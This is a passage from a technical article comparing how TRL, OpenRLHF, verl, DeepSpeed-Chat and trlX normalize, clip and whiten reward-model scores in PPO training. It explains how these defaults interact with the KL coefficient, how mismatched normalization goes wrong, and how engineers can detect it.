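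Saturation also weakens any penalty subtracted from the raw score. Fu and colleagues subtract a penalty for overlong responses before applying the sigmoid. If a response scores 9 points above the reference, a 2-point penalty lowers its sigmoid reward by only 0.0008. Subtracting the length penalty after the transform, as they do with the KL penalty, would preserve its strength.

The closest thing to a replication is a later set of experiments by Fu and colleagues themselves, on four base models and four reinforcement learning algorithms. They found that the centered sigmoid worked across the models and helped most with algorithms that use a critic, when the critic's predictions became unstable. They compared it only with raw scores.

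With GRPO, the choice of reward transform made little difference. GRPO's group normalization exactly cancels any fixed affine map, so raw, normalized and min-max scores gave similar training curves. The centered sigmoid did slightly better late in training. None of these runs showed reward hacking. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic, but the group normalization may also have helped, because it capped advantages at 2 in their groups of five.

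## What TRL, OpenRLHF and other libraries do by default

Teams that use an existing PPO library often adopt its normalization defaults without noticing them. These defaults differ enough between libraries that the same reward model and the same β can produce different training runs. To compare them, suppose the current policy's responses have raw scores with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, and one response scores 12.

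### TRL's older trainer

In TRL 0.11.0 (September 2024), users run the reward model themselves and pass its scores to the trainer. Hugging Face documents four optional operations, all off by default:

1. `use_score_scaling` divides each score by a running standard deviation.
2. `use_score_norm` also subtracts the running mean.
3. `score_clip` limits the score to a symmetric range.
4. `whiten_rewards` whitens the per-token rewards once the KL penalty is included. The code that *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* quotes from version 0.8.3 adds the mean back.

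The trainer then computes advantages and whitens them, with no option to turn the whitening off. By default, a score of 12 enters PPO as 12. With scaling it becomes 3, and with scaling and normalization it becomes 1.5.

Two of these options are easy to misuse. `use_score_norm` does nothing unless `use_score_scaling` is also on, so enabling it alone means training on raw scores. `score_clip` works alone, but its limit is then in the reward model's units. Hugging Face uses a limit of 0.5 in an example, which is half a standard deviation for normalized scores. Applied to the raw scores here, that limit would give 92% of responses a reward of 0.5.

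The older trainer's critic was also the kind that benefits most from centered scores. It is a value head, a small output layer attached to the policy network. By default that layer starts with random weights, so it has to learn the average of 6 from scratch. Because the policy and critic share a network, large errors in the critic's predictions also disturb the weights used to generate text.

The adaptive KL controller was on by default, with a starting β of 0.2, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000. These settings were close to OpenAI's 2019 settings for style tasks, but the default batch had 128 responses instead of 1,024. The controller's step is proportional to batch size, so on a single process β could change by at most 0.26% per batch. Correcting a tenfold error in the scale of the scores would take about 900 batches, compared with 114 in OpenAI's setup.

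### What the rewritten trainer kept

By version 0.14.0 (January 2025), Hugging Face had replaced this trainer with one based on Huang and colleagues' reproduction. In the documentation for version 1.9.0 (July 2026), Hugging Face lists only one of the four options, `whiten_rewards`, which is still off by default. The trainer has no setting for scaling, centering or clipping scores, and its KL coefficient, `kl_coef`, is fixed at 0.05. In a default run, a raw score of 12 enters PPO as 12, and the only rescaling is advantage whitening.

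The new trainer takes the critic as a separate model, which users can load from the reward model's weights. Those weights already contain most of the offset, so dropping the centering option matters less than it would have before. The scale of the scores matters more, because the KL coefficient β is now fixed and doesn't adjust to it. An engineer who rewrites an old script and keeps the defaults moves from an adaptive coefficient that starts at 0.2 to a constant 0.05.

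The new trainer can also penalize responses that lack an EOS token. It subtracts a positive number, `missing_eos_penalty`, from the reward model's score, whereas Huang and colleagues replace the score with −1. The default is no penalty, but Hugging Face recommends using one and sets it to 1.0 in both of its sample commands.

Subtraction has the advantage that its effect doesn't depend on where the reward model's zero lies. But it keeps the reward model's score for an unfinished text, which Huang and colleagues discarded as meaningless. If that score is 5, TRL lowers it to 4, half a standard deviation below the average response. Replacing the score with −1 would put the text 1.75 standard deviations below the average.

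PPO is no longer one of TRL's main methods. Its trainer is now in `trl.experimental`, and in August 2026 the index page of Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marked it as experimental. The page did not give that label to GRPO or RLOO, neither of which uses a critic.

### OpenRLHF

OpenRLHF's defaults also leave scores unnormalized, but its standard recipe doesn't. For version 0.10.2 (2026), OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists these settings:

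- `reward.normalize_enable` normalizes scores with a running mean and standard deviation. It is off unless the user adds it.
- `reward.clip_range` clips scores, by default to between −10 and 10.
- `algo.advantage.no_std_norm` stops the code from dividing advantages by their standard deviation, while still subtracting the mean. Without it, the code does both.
- `algo.kl.init_coef` sets β, by default to 0.01. It stays constant unless the user also sets a target divergence.

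The project has no option for whitening per-token rewards. As of October 2026, the PPO launch command in its README turns normalization on and sets β to 0.01. That command gives the response that scored 12 a reward of 1.5, while the defaults clip its score to 10.

The clip hardly matters for normalized scores. For raw scores, its effect depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If raw scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, the clip gives the top 16% of responses the same score. If a reward model scored every response near −40, it would be useless, because the clip would change every score to −10.

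The command in OpenRLHF's README uses a β of 0.01 with normalized scores, while TRL uses a β five times larger, 0.05, with raw scores. The two penalties would be equally strong if the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 5. The scores of Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward models have a standard deviation of 1.91, so for those models OpenRLHF's penalty is weaker by a factor of 2.6.

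TRL and OpenRLHF both estimate the penalty by default with the log-probability ratio k, called k1. TRL also offers k3, which is e⁻ᵏ − 1 + k and is never negative. Its documentation repeats a description of k3 as apparently "a strictly better estimator", while OpenRLHF calls k1 the only sensible choice when the penalty is part of the reward. The two estimators have the same average over the policy's samples, but they can differ greatly on a single response. For the four-token response in the earlier example, k1 adds up to 0.6 and k3 to 0.10, so switching estimators changes which responses PPO favors.

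It is less clear where OpenRLHF keeps the running statistics. Its *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* guide lists no option for saving a mean and standard deviation when training a reward model, but the normalization flag also appears in the command for running a reward model on its own server. Running statistics on a server would depend on every request it had received, so two training runs that shared it would affect each other's rewards. Engineers can check whether the server keeps running statistics by scoring the same response before and after a few hundred others and seeing whether the score changes.

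OpenRLHF's `reward.stop_properly_penalty_coef` changes the scores of responses that hit the length limit. A negative value replaces the score, similar to the approach of Huang and colleagues. A value between 0 and 1 multiplies the score, which works as a penalty only when the score is positive. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.5 raises it to −1, so a bad response would score higher if it were cut off. About half of all normalized scores are negative, so multiplying is a poor match for the README's PPO command, which normalizes scores.

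Version 0.10.2 also renamed every flag. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* maps `normalize_reward` to `reward.normalize_enable`, `reward_clip_range` to `reward.clip_range`, and `no_advantage_std_norm` to `algo.advantage.no_std_norm`. The parser no longer accepts the old names, so an outdated script should stop with an error instead of silently training on raw scores.

OpenRLHF, whose developers also proposed REINFORCE++, pools advantages from all devices before whitening them. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the library's speed and code length. The October 2025 revision reports that one epoch of PPO on 1,024 prompts took 237 seconds, compared with 855 for DeepSpeed-Chat. The paper mentions advantage normalization only as a technique that the library's design makes easy to add, and doesn't compare model quality with and without it.

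### verl, DeepSpeed-Chat and trlX

verl passes reward-model scores to PPO unchanged and whitens the advantages. Its GAE function, which verl adapted from TRL, computes the critic's targets first, as it should. In version 0.5 (July 2025), verl then whitens the advantages over response tokens, with no switch to prevent it. The function also skips text that the policy didn't write, such as the output of a tool, so those tokens don't distort the statistics. Users who want raw advantages have to edit the function or register their own.

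Qi and colleagues started from the verl code of June 16, 2026, and removed some of its defaults, including whitening. They kept verl's high default learning rate for the critic, which may be part of the reason their runs didn't need whitening.

DeepSpeed-Chat does the least rescaling. It clips the raw score to between −5 and 5, subtracts a KL penalty with β = 0.1, and doesn't whiten anything, so Xu and colleagues, who built on its code, had to add advantage whitening themselves.

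Clipping rewards at 5 is tight for a reward model whose average score is 6. A score of 12 is reduced to 5, and 60% of all responses are clipped to the same value. A fixed limit removes the incentive to push scores above it, but here the policy would lose most of its training signal before it had learned anything. Subtracting the average score of the reference demonstrations before clipping would help.

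trlX, whose last release dates from 2023, clips scores at ±10. Its `scale_reward` option can divide them by a running standard deviation or by that of the first responses sampled, but it doesn't subtract a mean and is off by default. In the Weights & Biases tutorial, the subtraction of each human summary's score happens in the user's own reward function, before trlX sees the number.

The table puts the settings together. "None" means that the library has no option for the operation.

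| Library | Zero point | Scale | Score clipping | Per-token whitening | Advantage whitening | Raw score of 12 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.11.0 | Running mean, off | Running deviation, off | Off | Off | Always on | 12 |
| TRL 1.9.0 | None | None | None | Off | Always on | 12 |
| OpenRLHF 0.10.2, defaults | Running mean, off | Running deviation, off | On, ±10 | None | On | 10 |
| OpenRLHF, README command | Running mean, on | Running deviation, on | On, ±10 | None | On | 1.5 |
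| verl | None | None | None | None | Always on with GAE | 12 |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | None | None | On, ±5 | None | None | 5 |
| trlX | None | Running or initial deviation, off | On, ±10 | None | On | 10 |

None of these libraries sets the average score of reference demonstrations to zero, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A team that wants this has to change the reward model's bias. TRL can center scores during reward model training through the `center_rewards_coefficient` setting. A Hugging Face forum thread, *Reward Model reward value range*, includes advice to set it to about 0.01.

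### Normalizing twice, or not at all

Teams often move reward models and values of β between libraries, but a β that works in one library can be wrong in another. For example, β = 0.01, tuned on normalized scores, may no longer work after a team switches trainers.

In one version of the mistake, the new trainer uses raw scores. In another, the reward model already normalizes its own output, as OpenAI's 2019 models did with their stored gain and bias, and the new trainer applies the same mean and standard deviation again, subtracting 6 and dividing by 4 a second time. The table compares both mistakes with the intended setup and with a trainer that uses running statistics to normalize output the reward model has already normalized. The last column shows the divergence at which the KL penalty would cancel a gain of 4 raw points, or one standard deviation.

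| What PPO receives | Mean | Standard deviation | Equivalent β on raw scores | Divergence that offsets the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores normalized once | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 100 nats |
| Raw scores | 6 | 4 | 0.01 | 400 nats |
| Scores normalized twice with the same constants | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 25 nats |
| Stored constants, then running statistics | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 100 nats |

The double normalization in the last row is harmless unless something clips the scores between the two steps. The second step computes running statistics from the scores it receives, so it undoes any earlier shift or division and gives the same result as normalizing the raw scores directly. Double normalization does damage when the second step instead uses constants that describe the raw scores.

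To use raw scores, the team should multiply β by 4, from 0.01 to 0.04. The forum advice to divide β by a when scores grow by a factor of a is backwards and would give 0.0025, which is sixteen times too small. TRL's current PPO trainer doesn't have score scaling or the adaptive controller, the two alternatives suggested in the forum advice.

These mistakes are hard to spot because the numbers engineers usually watch look normal. Advantage whitening gives the policy update the same overall size in all four cases, so the share of clipped tokens and the probability ratios are of little help. The critic's loss is more useful. Once the critic has learned the average, its loss is about 16 times what the team is used to on raw scores, and about a sixteenth on twice-normalized scores. Someone who sees only the larger loss might lower the critic's learning rate, which wouldn't fix the penalty.

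The problem appears later in the divergence from the supervised model. With raw scores, the divergence keeps climbing past the level where the old runs settled, and the scores climb with it. Training looks successful until someone reads the responses. With twice-normalized scores, the divergence levels off early and the responses barely improve, which is easy to mistake for too low a learning rate. Raising the learning rate would only make the policy reach the same balance between reward and penalty sooner.

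The quickest way to check how many times rewards have been normalized is to print the scores of two responses just before the trainer combines them with the KL penalty, which requires no training. Suppose the raw scores are 2 and 10, and normalization subtracts 6 and divides by 4. If the printed scores still differ by 8, they haven't been rescaled. One normalization gives −1 and 1, a gap of 2. A second with the same constants gives −1.75 and −1.25, a gap of 0.5. The gap is more useful than either score alone because shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change it.

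The next numbers to check are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the first batch, and the share of scores that equal a clipping limit. TRL logs the mean as `objective/scores` but not the standard deviation, so users have to add that themselves. The KL penalty isn't informative yet because it is zero while the policy is identical to the supervised model.

After a few dozen batches, the KL penalty becomes the best guide to whether the scores have the intended scale. Its relative size is β times the average divergence of a response, which TRL logs as `objective/kl`, divided by the standard deviation of the scores that enter PPO. At 20 nats, this ratio would be 20% in the run the team intended, 5% with raw scores and 80% with twice-normalized scores. Hugging Face recommends watching `objective/rlhf_reward`, the score minus the penalty, which should keep rising. That works for TRL's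 raw scores, but not for scores normalized with recent statistics.

Fixed penalties also need to be converted. A `missing_eos_penalty` of 1.0 equals one standard deviation of normalized scores, a quarter of a standard deviation of these raw scores, and four standard deviations of scores normalized twice. If `val/num_eos_tokens`, TRL's count of end-of-sequence tokens, falls after switching to raw scores, the penalty may have become too weak to make the policy finish its responses.
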